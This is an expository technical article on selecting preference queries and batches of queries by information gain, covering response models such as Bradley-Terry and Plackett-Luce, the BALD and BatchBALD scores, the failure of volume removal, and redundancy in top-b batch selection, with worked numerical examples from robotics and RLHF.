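# Choosing batches of preference questions and questions with several options by information gain

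## Preference queries and the information in one answer

Preference learning is the part of machine learning that works out what people want from the choices they make. A system shows someone two robot movements, or two replies from a chatbot, asks which is better, and uses the answer to update its estimate of the person's preferences. Engineers use the method to teach robots how to drive or reach for things, and to train language models, where it is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human answers are slow and expensive to collect, which is why a lot of research goes into choosing the questions. A designer must decide how many questions to ask at once and how many options to show in each, and both decisions depend on how much a single answer is likely to reveal.

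### Why people compare, and what it costs

Asking a person to demonstrate what they want is more direct than asking them to compare options, but it often works badly. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, a dissertation on robot learning, explains that this is because people struggle to steer an arm with many joints, and because their own habits can differ from what they want of a machine (some drivers seem to want a self-driving car to be more timid than they are). In one of the dissertation's experiments, 15 people trained a real robot arm in two ways, once with five demonstrations and once with a single demonstration plus 15 comparisons. They judged the robot trained with comparisons significantly better at the task. Demonstrations are also harder to give for text. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that telling a good answer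 from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

Another alternative is to ask for a score. *The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) describes the tradeoff between ratings and comparisons. A rating takes one click, but the best items tend to cluster at the top of the scale, where their scores no longer distinguish them. A comparison does distinguish them, but it requires holding two items in mind at once, which takes effort when the items are long texts or videos. Most published findings favour comparisons, though Fageot and colleagues argue for collecting both.

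Lambert says good preference data for a language model costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, or millions, and describes a contract of about $500,000 as small. Each answer provides very little information. A comparison shows only that one whole performance was preferred to another, whereas a demonstration gives an action for every moment of a task.

### Reward functions and beliefs

A query is one question put to a person. It consists of a set of K options and a response format, which fixes what the person returns: the best option, say, or a full ranking. Behind the answers, the theory assumes a reward function, an unknown function R that gives each option a number, higher for options the person likes more. The usual simplification is a weighted sum of features,

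$$R(x) = w \cdot \Phi(x),$$

where Φ(x) lists measurable facts about option x and the weight vector w says how much each one matters. In a driving simulator that turns up throughout this literature, the features are the car's distance from the middle of the lane, its speed, its heading and its distance from other cars. Learning what someone wants then comes down to learning four numbers.

Assuming a linear reward can make predictions less accurate. In a mini-golf experiment that Bıyık describes, people scored eight targets, and the best shot under any linear reward always lay near a corner of the area the robot could reach. After the same 15 queries, a more flexible model predicted people's choices significantly better than a linear one.

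The system never knows w exactly. It holds a belief, a probability distribution p(w) over the possible weight vectors, and updates it with Bayes' rule each time an answer a to a query Q arrives:

$$p(w \mid a, Q) \propto P(a \mid Q, w)\, p(w).$$

Each candidate weight vector w gains or loses probability according to how well it would have predicted the answer. This update assumes that an answer depends only on w and the current query, so it ignores the possibility that a person is tired or bored by question 40 and answers differently than at question 1. After a few updates the belief has no simple formula, so programs represent it with M posterior samples, which are weight vectors drawn at random in proportion to their probability.

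### Models of how people answer

Bayes' rule needs P(a | Q, w), the chance that a person with weights w gives answer a. For pairs the standard choice is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the odds depend only on the difference in reward:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}.$$

When two options have equal rewards, the person is equally likely to choose either. A reward gap of 1 gives the better option a 73% chance of being chosen, and a gap of 2.2 gives it 90%. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2026) traces an explanation of the formula through economics, in which the person sees each option's reward with some random error added and picks the option that looks highest. Errors with a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, lead to the Bradley-Terry model. Gaussian errors lead to a similar model that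 goes back to Thurstone in 1927.

For the best of K options the formula becomes the softmax,

$$P(\text{pick } i) = \frac{e^{\beta R(x_i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{\beta R(x_j)}},$$

where the rationality coefficient β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 every pick is random, and as β grows the best option wins almost every time. Many papers fix β at 1 and let the scale of the rewards do its job.

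The Plackett-Luce model extends this to a full ranking. The person picks a best option by the softmax, sets it aside, picks a best from what remains, and carries on until nothing is left. With β = 1, the chance of the ranking x₁, x₂, …, x_K is the product of those picks:

$$P(x_1 \succ x_2 \succ \dots \succ x_K) = \prod_{i=1}^{K} \frac{e^{R(x_i)}}{\sum_{j=i}^{K} e^{R(x_j)}}.$$

Under the Plackett-Luce model, if three options have rewards 2, 1 and 0, the first is ranked top with probability 0.665. The second then beats the third with probability 0.731, so the probability of ranking all three in the true order is 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.486. With two options, the model reduces to Bradley-Terry. Myers, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*, chose Plackett-Luce for robot preferences because it extends the softmax model that roboticists already used.

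These models are convenient but wrong in ways that matter here. People can split 50–50 between two answers because the answers are equally good, or because one contains a subtle error that few readers catch. Bradley-Terry treats both cases as a small gap in reward. In *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) gives each query its own β to represent how much attention the person pays to the difference between the answers. In votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where the public compares language models, Xing also found larger preference cycles than sampling noise would produce, which no single reward function can reproduce.

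### Measuring an answer in bits

Entropy measures uncertainty. For a quantity X that takes each value x with probability P(x),

$$H(X) = -\sum_x P(x) \log_2 P(x),$$

in bits. A fair coin has 1 bit, eight equally likely possibilities have 3, and a certainty has 0. For a yes-no answer with probability p of yes, the shorthand is h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), so that h(0.5) = 1 and h(0.9) = 0.469.

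The information gain of a query is the drop in the entropy of the belief that the system should expect when the answer arrives:

$$IG(Q) = H(w) - \mathbb{E}_a\big[H(w \mid a, Q)\big].$$

The average runs over the possible answers, weighted by how likely the current belief makes them. This is the mutual information between the answer and the reward function. Mutual information is symmetric, since an answer reveals exactly as much about w as knowing w would reveal about the answer, and so the same number has a second form:

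$$IG(Q) = H(a \mid Q) - \mathbb{E}_w\big[H(a \mid Q, w)\big].$$

The first term is the system's uncertainty about what the person will say. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even if the system knew the reward function, because the person is not perfectly consistent. A good query has a large first term and a small second one, which means that the system cannot predict the answer but the person would answer fairly consistently, whatever their tastes.

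To illustrate both forms, suppose only two hypotheses about the person remain and they are equally likely. Under the first, the person prefers A by a reward gap of 2.2, and under the second, B by the same gap, so under either one the person chooses the preferred option 90% of the time. In the first form, the belief starts with an entropy of 1 bit. Either answer moves it to 90–10, which has an entropy of h(0.9) = 0.469 bits, so the drop is 0.531 bits. In the second form, both answers are equally likely under the system's current belief, so the answer has an entropy of 1 bit, of which 0.469 bits is noise in the person's choice. The gain is again 1 − h(0.9) = 0.531 bits.

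One answer to a pairwise query yields at most 1 bit, and only if the person never makes mistakes. Ten perfect answers could distinguish at most 1,024 reward functions. If each answer yields 0.531 bits, it takes at least 19 answers to get the same ten bits.

The result also depends heavily on the response model. If the person in the example is half as attentive as the system assumes, the effective gap falls from 2.2 to 1.1, reliability falls from 90% to 75%, and the true gain is 0.189 bits, about a third of the predicted figure. Xing shows that for weak signals the information in a label falls in proportion to the square of β, and that ordinary comparison data cannot in general distinguish low attention from a small reward gap. The calculated information gain is therefore a prediction that will be inaccurate if β is badly calibrated.

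### Computing the score

The two forms are mathematically equal, but the second is much easier to compute. The first needs the entropy of a belief over w, which may have dozens of dimensions, and estimates of such entropies from samples are prone to bias. It also needs a separate update of the belief for every possible answer to every candidate query. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) searched a pool of N = 500,000 candidate pairs. With two possible answers per pair, the first form would require a million updates before the system could ask a question. The second form uses probabilities over the K possible answers, and the same set of samples from the current belief can be used for every candidate query.

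With M posterior samples w₁, …, w_M, the estimate that Bıyık and colleagues derive is

$$IG(Q) \approx \frac{1}{M} \sum_{a} \sum_{m=1}^{M} P(a \mid Q, w_m)\, \log_2 \frac{M \cdot P(a \mid Q, w_m)}{\sum_{m'=1}^{M} P(a \mid Q, w_{m'})}.$$

The fraction is the probability of answer a under one sample divided by its average probability over all samples. Where the samples agree, the fraction is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the query's information gain is 0. In the example above, with one sample for each hypothesis, answer A contributes 0.9 × log₂ 1.8 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.2 = 0.531. Answer B contributes the same, and half the sum is again 0.531. For M = 100 and two options, scoring one query takes 200 choice probabilities and some arithmetic.

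Lindley proposed choosing experiments by expected information in 1956. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) applied the idea to preferences in this convenient form in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*. They called the method Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, or BALD, because the best query is the one on which plausible hypotheses most confidently disagree. They built it for yes-no classification, then extended it to preferences by treating a pair of items as a single input with the label "first one preferred". The score has since been applied to language models. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) reports that a pair-selection method based on information gain produced better data when the annotation budget was tight.

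BALD optimizes only the next query. Finding the best whole sequence of queries is NP-hard (no known method does it efficiently in general), so systems choose greedily, asking the best single query, updating on the answer, and choosing again. In 2019, Bıyık and colleagues stated a guarantee that the greedy sequence comes close to the best one. But in 2022 Bıyık wrote that information gain offers no such guarantee when each query depends on earlier answers, and Myers and colleagues note that in some contrived cases the greedy choice does far worse. The main argument for the greedy approach is that it works well in practice.

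### A score that fails: volume removal

Before information gain took over in robotics, the popular score was volume removal. It measures how much probability an answer should strike from the belief before the system rescales the remainder to sum to one. Write P(a) for the predicted probability of answer a, averaged over the belief. The score is then

$$VR(Q) = 1 - \sum_a P(a)^2.$$

It is highest when the system finds all answers equally likely, which sounds sensible. But Bıyık and colleagues proved, as their Theorem 1, that a query made of K identical options gets the top score. The squares of K probabilities that sum to 1 add up to at least 1/K, so no query can score above 1 − 1/K. Identical options split the answers evenly whatever the person wants, and so they reach that limit exactly. (The printed proof averages the squares where it should square the averages, a slip that leaves the theorem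 standing.)

Pairwise queries with two equally likely hypotheses show how far apart the scores can be:

| Query | Chance of picking A under hypothesis 1 | Chance of picking A under hypothesis 2 | Volume removal | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical options | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 90% reliable answer | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.531 |
| Certain answer | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Certain under one hypothesis, indifferent under the other | 1 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.311 |

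Volume removal gives the first three rows the same score and ranks the useless query above the one in the last row, because it measures only the system's uncertainty, not the person's. Houlsby and colleagues had warned that scores that keep only the first entropy term have the same problem and repeatedly select the noisiest questions.

Volume removal did work in published experiments, because the search for its maximum usually stopped at a local maximum where the options differed, though often only slightly. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a robot that asks whether it should reach for a plate at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second.

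They also compared the two scores on people. Fifteen participants answered questions about a simulated car and a ball-tossing robot, and twelve about a real robot arm. Each sequence had 30 questions, 15 from each method in random order. People rated the information-gain questions easier in all three settings (p < 0.005). For the car and the tossing robot, they also preferred the behaviour learned from those questions. The groups were small, but information gain also led to faster learning in simulations with 100 random reward functions on each of four tasks.

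### Getting more from each round

The answer to a pairwise query gives at most one bit of information, and each round of asking adds delay. In the robot-arm study with demonstrations, the system took about 45 seconds to compute each query, and several participants complained about the wait. Lambert reports that companies that label data for language models deliver it in weekly instalments, so the next question can't be reconsidered after every answer.

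One remedy is to send a batch of b queries, all chosen before any of their answers comes back. The person no longer waits between questions, and several people can work in parallel. But the answers may give overlapping information, so a batch needs a score for all its answers together, called its joint information gain. The other remedy is to put more options into each query. A best pick among K options can carry up to log₂ K bits, and a full ranking can carry even more, provided the person can keep track of all K options and still judge them well.

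## Why the highest-scoring queries repeat each other

Top-b selection scores every candidate query by its information gain and puts the b highest in the batch. For a batch of ten, this tends to produce ten versions of one question. Each version would be informative on its own, but their answers overlap, so adding up the individual scores counts the shared information more than once.

### Scoring a batch as a whole

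The joint information gain of a batch is the drop in uncertainty about the reward function that the system should expect once all b answers are in. It has the same two forms as the score of a single query, with the whole list of answers in place of one:

$$IG(Q_1,\dots,Q_b) = H(w) - \mathbb{E}\big[H(w \mid a_1,\dots,a_b)\big] = H(a_1,\dots,a_b) - \mathbb{E}_w\big[H(a_1,\dots,a_b \mid w)\big].$$

Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal (2019), in *BatchBALD*, proposed this as an extension of the BALD score, for choosing which images a person should label. Top-b selection maximises the sum IG(Q₁) + … + IG(Q_b) instead. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, tried the same shortcut on robot preferences with a volume-removal score. They point out that it treats the answers in a batch as independent, which they admit is not a valid assumption. (They call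 it "greedy selection", but it is not the greedy algorithm that builds a batch by joint gain.)

To see what the sum gets wrong, take two queries with answers a₁ and a₂. Assume that the person's errors on one have nothing to do with their errors on the other. Anyone who already knew w would then get no help from the first answer in predicting the second, and the noise in the two answers adds up:

$$H(a_1,a_2 \mid w) = H(a_1 \mid w) + H(a_2 \mid w).$$

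The system does not know w, so for the system the first answer often does help to predict the second. The entropy of the pair therefore falls short of the sum by the mutual information between the answers:

$$H(a_1,a_2) = H(a_1) + H(a_2) - I(a_1;a_2).$$

Subtracting the noise, averaged over w, from this entropy and grouping the terms by query gives

$$IG(Q_1,Q_2) = IG(Q_1) + IG(Q_2) - I(a_1;a_2).$$

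The last term, the redundancy of the pair, measures how much of the second answer the system could have predicted from the first.

The same argument works for any b. Rubashevskii, Kotova and Panov (2023), in *Scalable Batch Acquisition for Deep Bayesian Active Learning*, prove that the excess of the sum over the joint gain is exactly the total correlation of the answers:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{b} IG(Q_i) - IG(Q_1,\dots,Q_b) = \sum_{i=1}^{b} H(a_i) - H(a_1,\dots,a_b).$$

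Total correlation is never negative, so the joint gain never exceeds the sum of the individual gains. The two are equal only when the answers are independent under the current belief.

Adding up the overlaps between pairs of answers can understate or overstate the redundancy of a large batch. Suppose a person who never makes mistakes compares A with B, A with C, and B with C, and all six orders of the three items are equally likely. Any two of the answers share only 0.082 bits, which makes 0.245 bits for the three pairs. Each answer alone is worth 1 bit, but the three together identify one of six orders, which is worth log₂ 6 = 2.585 bits, so the true redundancy is 3 − 2.585 = 0.415 bits. The pairwise sum is too low here because it misses the cases where two answers together determine the third, as when A beats B and B beats C.

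Exact copies produce the opposite error, making the estimate too low. Four copies of a query with noiseless answers have individual gains totaling 4 bits and six pairwise overlaps of 1 bit each, so the estimate is −2 bits when the true joint gain is 1 bit. In *Speeding Up BatchBALD*, Kirsch (2023) found that a score with only pairwise corrections worked for small batches of images, but turned negative as the batch grew and eventually performed worse than random selection.

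### An example with two tastes

Suppose a user has two unknown yes-no tastes, such as whether they like fast driving and whether they mind sharp turns. The tastes are independent, and the system considers yes and no equally likely for each. Queries 1 and 2 both test the first taste, and the user's answer to each matches that taste 90% of the time. Query 3 tests the second taste, and the answer matches it 80% of the time. As before, a 90% reliable answer gives 0.531 bits of information, and query 3 gives 1 − h(0.8) = 0.278 bits.

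Top-2 selection takes queries 1 and 2, whose information gains sum to 1.062 bits. Together they can't provide that much information, because both test the same yes-no taste, and there is only 1 bit to learn about it.

The joint gain depends on how often the two answers agree. Both are faithful with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and both are mistaken with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so they agree 82% of the time. The four possible pairs of answers have probabilities 0.41, 0.41, 0.09 and 0.09, and an entropy of 1.680 bits. Independent answers would have an entropy of 2 bits, so the mutual information between the answers is 0.320 bits. Subtracting this from the sum of the two separate gains gives a joint gain of 1.062 − 0.320 = 0.742 bits.

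Calculating the gain from the drop in uncertainty about the taste gives the same number. When the answers agree, the system assigns 98.8% probability to one taste, which leaves 0.095 bits of uncertainty. When they disagree, the probability returns to 50%, which leaves 1 bit. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.82 × 0.095 + 0.18 × 1 = 0.258 bits, so the gain is 1 − 0.258 = 0.742 bits.

Queries 1 and 3 have unrelated answers, so their gains add up to 0.809 bits. Query 2, the repeat, is a worse choice to pair with query 1, even though on its own it scores almost twice as high as query 3.

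The repeat still adds 0.742 − 0.531 = 0.211 bits, because people make mistakes and a second answer helps to average them out. If the user answered query 3 with only 75% reliability, query 3 would provide 0.189 bits, so the repeat would be the better choice and a blanket rule against repeats would wrongly exclude it.

The value of a repeat depends on how noisy the answers are:

| Reliability of each answer | Gain from one answer (bits) | Extra gain from a repeat (bits) | Repeat as a share of the first |
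|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 90% | 0.531 | 0.211 | 40% |
| 75% | 0.189 | 0.143 | 76% |
| 60% | 0.029 | 0.028 | 96% |

When a person's answers are very unreliable, repeating a question is nearly as informative as asking it the first time, so even a batch chosen by a joint score can contain the same query twice. Ober, Diethe and colleagues (2025), in *Big Batch Bayesian Active Learning by Considering Predictive Probabilities*, show a small classification problem in which the best batch of two, by joint information gain, is a single point chosen twice. They consider this a defect, and their own score, which favours distinct points, reached higher accuracy on a standard set of photographs. By the arithmetic above, though, the repeat is legitimate if the noise model is right and the aim is to learn the underlying function rather than to classify new photographs accurately.

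### How comparisons come to overlap

Information gain changes smoothly with the features of a query, so a small change to the best query barely lowers its score. In a pool of several hundred thousand pairs, the best pair has many close neighbours, which fill the top of the list. *APReL* (2021), which describes a software library for preference learning, warns that the top few queries are nearly identical and that most become redundant once the user has answered one of them.

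The plainest overlap is the same pair with its sides swapped. "A or B?" and "B or A?" look like different entries in a pool, but under the Bradley-Terry model they are exact repeats with the answer reversed. Houlsby and colleagues give a formula that covers this case and milder ones. Write k(x, y) for the covariance between the rewards of options x and y under the current belief. The covariance between the reward gap in "A or B?" and the gap in "C or D?" is then

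$$k(A,C) + k(B,D) - k(A,D) - k(B,C).$$

If the rewards of different options are uncorrelated and each has variance 1, the gap between any two rewards has variance 2. Swapping the two options in a question flips the sign of the gap, so the original and swapped gaps have a covariance of −2 and a correlation of −1.

Two comparisons can also share one option. "A or B?" and "A or C?" have a covariance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5, since a high reward for A makes A likely to win both. For the error-free person above, who had six equally likely orders, the two answers overlap by only 0.082 bits out of 2. But if B and C resemble each other, the correlation approaches 1 and the second comparison nearly repeats the first.

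Overlap is harder to spot when the options are all different. With a linear reward, the chance of each answer depends only on w · ψ, where ψ = Φ(A) − Φ(B) is the difference vector. Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, therefore treat ψ as a full description of what a pairwise query can reveal. Suppose one query shows cars at 60 and 50 km/h, and the faster car passes a metre closer to its neighbour. Another query shows cars at 100 and 90 km/h with the same difference in distance. The person watches four different clips, but the difference vectors are equal, so under the model the second query is a repeat of the first. If one vector is twice as long as the other and points the same way, the queries test the same trade-off with different reliability, and their answers still overlap. (A real driver may well care more about that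 metre at 100 km/h. A linear model has no way to learn this from the second query unless its features include such an interaction.)

### When one answer affects the next

The bound on the joint gain rests on the assumption that answers are independent given the reward function. Without it, the identity for two queries gains another term:

$$IG(Q_1,Q_2) = IG(Q_1) + IG(Q_2) - I(a_1;a_2) + I(a_1;a_2 \mid w).$$

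The new term measures how strongly the person's errors depend on each other, and it can raise the joint gain above the sum of the individual gains. Suppose two queries test different tastes with 80% reliability, and the person's only possible mistake is to mix up the buttons for the whole batch, so that both answers are right or both are wrong. The individual gains sum to 0.556 bits. The joint gain is 2 − 0.722 = 1.278 bits, because the single shared mistake adds only 0.722 bits of noise. Comparing the two answers shows for certain whether the tastes match. A system that assumes independent errors could not use this information, because it would need to know that a mix-up affects both answers.

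In practice, dependence is more likely to make the calculated gain too high, because a person who recognises a repeated question may give the same answer again. If the user in the example copies their first answer half the time, the repeat adds 0.079 bits instead of 0.211. If they always copy it, the repeat adds nothing.

Earlier questions also affect later answers when nothing is repeated. In *Sequential effects in preference decision*, people's preference for an item shifted towards their preference for the item before it. The direction of this carry-over is hard to predict. *Sequential biases on subjective judgments* describes a 1968 experiment in which loudness judgments shifted towards the previous sound but away from sounds two to five places back. *The intrinsic variance of beauty judgment* describes a test for carry-over that a designer can use. People rate the same items twice, with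 some seeing the same order both times and others seeing a new order the second time. If order matters, ratings should change more in the group that saw a new order.

The order of options within a pair matters too. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), an experiment on preferences for text and audio, found a strong recency bias when people were given the options one after the other. Reversing the order turns the bias against the other option, so a reversed pair is not an exact repeat, and asking both ways helps to cancel the bias. Asking twice in the same order would reproduce the bias and make it look like a preference.

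People tire at different rates, and the system can't observe how tired someone is, so errors on neighbouring questions have a common cause besides the reward function. A standard update wrongly treats the resulting pattern as evidence about taste. A predictable rise in fatigue would only make later answers less reliable, without breaking the independence assumption. In the example above, a repeat at 80% reliability instead of 90% adds 0.105 bits.

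The evidence on fatigue is mixed. Much of it comes from discrete choice experiments, surveys in which people choose repeatedly between described alternatives. *Discrete choice experiments*, a primer on the method, reports some evidence that answers get noisier and more people drop out as the number of choices approaches 20, though the first few answers may be noisy too. Answers also got noisier towards the end in *Testing a discrete choice experiment including duration to value health states*. But *How Much Credence Does It Take?*, a Swedish study of beef buyers who made 22 choices each, cites a review of five datasets that found no fatigue effect. *Balancing the rota* found that a question's position had only a small effect on nurses' answers over 12 choices about shift patterns, although their dislike of losing whole weekends grew as they went on. For a batch of ten short comparisons, fatigue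 is probably a smaller worry than memory and carry-over.

### Testing top-b selection on duplicated images

An image-labelling experiment shows most clearly how redundancy does harm. Kirsch and colleagues took MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and added two copies of every training image, with slight random noise so that no two were identical. They started a neural network with 20 labelled images, two of each digit, and then selected more images to label in batches of 10. They estimated information gain with M = 10 samples from the belief over the network's parameters and ran each method six times.

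Top-b selection did worse than picking images at random. An informative image has copies that are about equally informative, so they enter the batch together, and here the labels carry almost no noise for a repeat to average out. Selection by joint information gain coped with the copies. The researchers also varied the number of copies and counted the labels that the network needed to reach 90% accuracy:

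| Extra copies of each image | Labels needed with top-b selection | Labels needed with joint selection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 100 |
| 1 | 160 | 100 |
| 2 | 280 | 100 |
| 4 | 300 | 100 |

Artificial copies exaggerate the problem, but top-b selection also failed without them. On a larger set of letters and digits with 47 classes, it did not beat random choice even with batches of five. Rubashevskii and colleagues found that it was worse than random choice for about the first 2,000 labels on photographs of house numbers, with batches of 50. Kirsch and Gal (2021) add in *PowerEvaluationBALD* that real collections of unlabelled data often contain duplicates.

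Results for preference queries are less dramatic. Bıyık and colleagues simulated error-free users with 100 random reward functions on each of five robotics tasks, and drew batches of 10 from a pool of 500,000 pairs. Top-b selection ranked last of six batch methods overall. In earlier simulations by Bıyık and Sadigh, it was the worst of four batch methods but still learned faster than random questioning. Random questioning is a weak baseline there, since many random pairs reveal little about the reward function.

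## Selecting a batch by its joint information gain

Computing the joint information gain of every possible batch usually takes too much computation, since a pool of 500,000 pairs contains about 2.7 × 10⁵⁰ different batches of ten. *BayesAME* (2026), which describes a method for choosing test items to run on an AI model, gives a formula quick enough to score every pair of items, but even there, checking every batch soon becomes infeasible as batches get larger.

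Greedy joint selection needs only one pass through the pool for each query it adds. Kirsch and colleagues developed an efficient version, BatchBALD, for labelling images. It also works for comparisons with almost no changes.

### Building the batch one query at a time

For pairwise queries the procedure is as follows.

1. Draw M posterior samples from the current belief and keep them until the batch is complete.
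2. For every query in the pool and every sample, compute the probability of each answer.
3. Put the query with the highest individual information gain into the batch. Store its answer probabilities in a table with one row per answer and one column per sample.
4. For every remaining query, compute the joint information gain of the batch with that query added. Add the query that gives the highest value.
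5. Update the table. Each old row becomes two, one for each answer to the new query, and each entry is the old entry times the probability of the new answer under the same sample.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the batch has b queries, then put them all to the person.

Here is a small case with M = 4 samples and a pool of three queries. The middle columns give the chance that the person picks option A.

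| Query | w₁ | w₂ | w₃ | w₄ | Individual gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.531 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.405 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.198 |

Query 1 goes into the batch first. Adding query 2 would bring the joint gain to 0.696 bits, and adding query 3 would bring it to 0.729, so query 3 goes in next, even though it scores half as much as query 2 on its own. The table now has four rows, and the row for "A both times" contains 0.72, 0.18, 0.07 and 0.03.

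### The easy term and the hard term

For a batch of n queries, the joint gain is the entropy of the whole answer pattern minus the noise in the person's answers:

$$IG(Q_1,\dots,Q_n) \approx H(a_1,\dots,a_n) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(a_i \mid Q_i, w_m).$$

The noise term is the sum of the individual queries' noise, as it was for two queries. Once w is fixed, the probability of a pattern of answers is the product of the separate answer probabilities, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. The system can therefore compute each query's noise once and reuse it.

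The pattern entropy does not split in this way, because the system doesn't know w and has to average over the samples:

$$P(a_1,\dots,a_n) \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(a_i \mid Q_i, w_m), \qquad H(a_1,\dots,a_n) = -\sum_{a_1,\dots,a_n} P(a_1,\dots,a_n)\log_2 P(a_1,\dots,a_n).$$

The probability of an answer pattern is an average of products, so multiplying the average probabilities for each query doesn't give it. In the small case above, the person picks A with probability 0.5 on each query but picks A on both with probability 0.39, whereas multiplying the averages gives 0.25. This difference reflects the overlap that the joint score has to include, and the only exact way to include it is to go through all the patterns. The stored table keeps the computation manageable, since multiplying it by the new query's answer probabilities and dividing by M gives every pattern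 probability in one matrix product.

Dropping the noise term and maximising the pattern entropy alone can select a less informative batch. Krause and Guestrin (2012), in *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models*, compared selection by entropy with selection by information gain on temperature sensors in a laboratory. Five sensors chosen by information gain predicted temperatures more accurately than any set of up to 20 chosen by entropy. On motorway traffic detectors, the sets chosen by entropy had slightly less information gain than random sets.

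### Counting the answer patterns

A batch of b pairwise queries has 2^b possible answer patterns. There are K^b patterns if the person picks the best of K options in each query, and (K!)^b if they rank all K. The last column below shows the largest batch size with at most 10,000 patterns.

| Answer to each query | Possible answers | Patterns, b = 5 | Patterns, b = 10 | Queries within 10,000 patterns |
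|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better of 2 | 2 | 32 | 1,024 | 13 |
| Best of 4 | 4 | 1,024 | about 1 million | 6 |
| Ranking of 3 | 6 | 7,776 | about 60 million | 5 |
| One of 10 digit labels | 10 | 100,000 | 10 billion | 4 |
| Ranking of 4 | 24 | about 8 million | about 63 trillion | 2 |

At each step, Kirsch and colleagues either enumerated all the patterns or sampled 10,000 of them, whichever was faster. In practice they enumerated for roughly the first four images in a batch and sampled after that, because four images with ten possible labels have exactly 10,000 patterns. A batch of ten pairwise comparisons has fewer patterns than that, so a designer can enumerate throughout. With rankings of four options, sampling should become faster at about the third query.

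To sample a pattern, the program picks one posterior sample at random and uses it to simulate a person's answers to the queries already in the batch. It then computes how uncertain the answer to a candidate query remains given those answers. The average over many simulated patterns is the entropy that the candidate adds, and the same patterns can be used for every candidate.

Write C for the number of possible answers to a query and S for the number of sampled patterns. The cost of the whole procedure is then

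$$O\big(b \cdot C \cdot \min(C^b, S) \cdot N \cdot M\big),$$

compared with O(C^b · N^b · M) for finding the best batch by brute force. For ten pairs from a pool of 500,000, with 100 posterior samples, enumeration takes about 10¹¹ multiplications, which a graphics card can do in seconds.

Published run times are much longer because they come from images with ten classes. In *Stochastic Batch Acquisition for Deep Active Learning*, Kirsch, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) found that BatchBALD took 566 seconds to select a batch of 10 from a pool of 10,000 images, and over eight hours to select a batch of 500. Top-b selection took 0.2 seconds in both cases. They write that BatchBALD rarely scales beyond batches of five to ten.

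### Why all the queries must share their samples

The formula for the pattern probability multiplies the probabilities of the answers to different queries under the same w_m. If a program draws fresh samples for each query, it multiplies the probability of one hypothetical person's answer to query 1 by the probability of a different person's answer to query 2. Those answers are unrelated, so the joint score no longer accounts for overlap between the queries and becomes the sum that top-b selection uses.

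In the small case above, for example, the answers to queries 1 and 2 share 0.240 bits. If the program swaps the columns for w₂ and w₃ when it scores query 2, the probabilities in that row become 0.9, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.1. Query 2 still has an individual gain of 0.405 bits, but its answer appears to share only 0.005 bits with the answer to query 1, so the program would choose query 2 over query 3.

This bug is easy to introduce with neural networks. Kirsch and colleagues obtained their posterior samples by dropout, which switches off a random part of the network at each prediction, so they had to hold each random pattern fixed while the network scored the whole pool. For top-b selection they deliberately let the patterns vary, because the extra noise usually improved its results, presumably by breaking up the clusters of near-copies. With a linear reward, the samples are a list of weight vectors,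 and the program only has to avoid redrawing them halfway through a batch.

### The ceiling of log₂ M bits

When a program enumerates every pattern, its estimate of the joint gain can never exceed log₂ M bits, however large the batch. To see why, imagine that the belief really did consist of the M samples and nothing else, each with probability 1/M. The estimate would then be the exact information gain. But the entropy of such a belief is log₂ M, and no set of answers can remove more uncertainty than there is. The ceiling is 3.3 bits for 10 samples, 6.6 for 100 and about 10 for 1,000. (Sampling the patterns adds noise that can push an estimate slightly over the line.)

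Suppose that M = 10, the person never makes mistakes, and the pool is rich enough to split the samples in any way. The best first query divides the ten samples 5–5 and adds 1 bit. The second divides each group of five into 2 and 3, which adds 0.971 bits, and the third adds 0.951. The fourth separates the last two pairs of samples and adds 0.400 bits. Now every sample predicts a different answer pattern, the estimate is 3.322 bits, and every remaining query in the pool adds zero. In a batch of ten, the last six picks therefore depend only on the order of the pool, even though each of those questions might provide close to a full bit of information about the real person.

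Noisy answers make the saturation gradual. Candidates for the later picks then all score a little above zero, and the small differences between them mostly reflect which samples the program happened to draw. Using few samples also distorts the early picks. A query that splits the full belief 80–20 will split ten random samples evenly 2.6% of the time, so in a pool of half a million queries, thousands can look balanced by chance.

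To check whether M samples are enough, a designer can compare the joint score with its ceiling, log₂ M, as the batch grows, or run the selection twice with fresh samples and see where the two batches stop resembling each other. Ten answers at 90% reliability can carry at most 5.3 bits. That is close to the ceiling of 6.6 bits with 100 samples, but well below the ceiling of about 10 bits with 1,000. Sampling a linear reward function takes little compute, so there's little reason to use few samples. Sampling a neural network takes more, and Kirsch and colleagues used only 10 samples in two of their experiments and 100 for plain digits. In the plain-digits experiment, accuracy dropped slightly at batches of 40. They suspect this was due to noise in the estimates, but the 6.6-bit ceiling may also have contributed.

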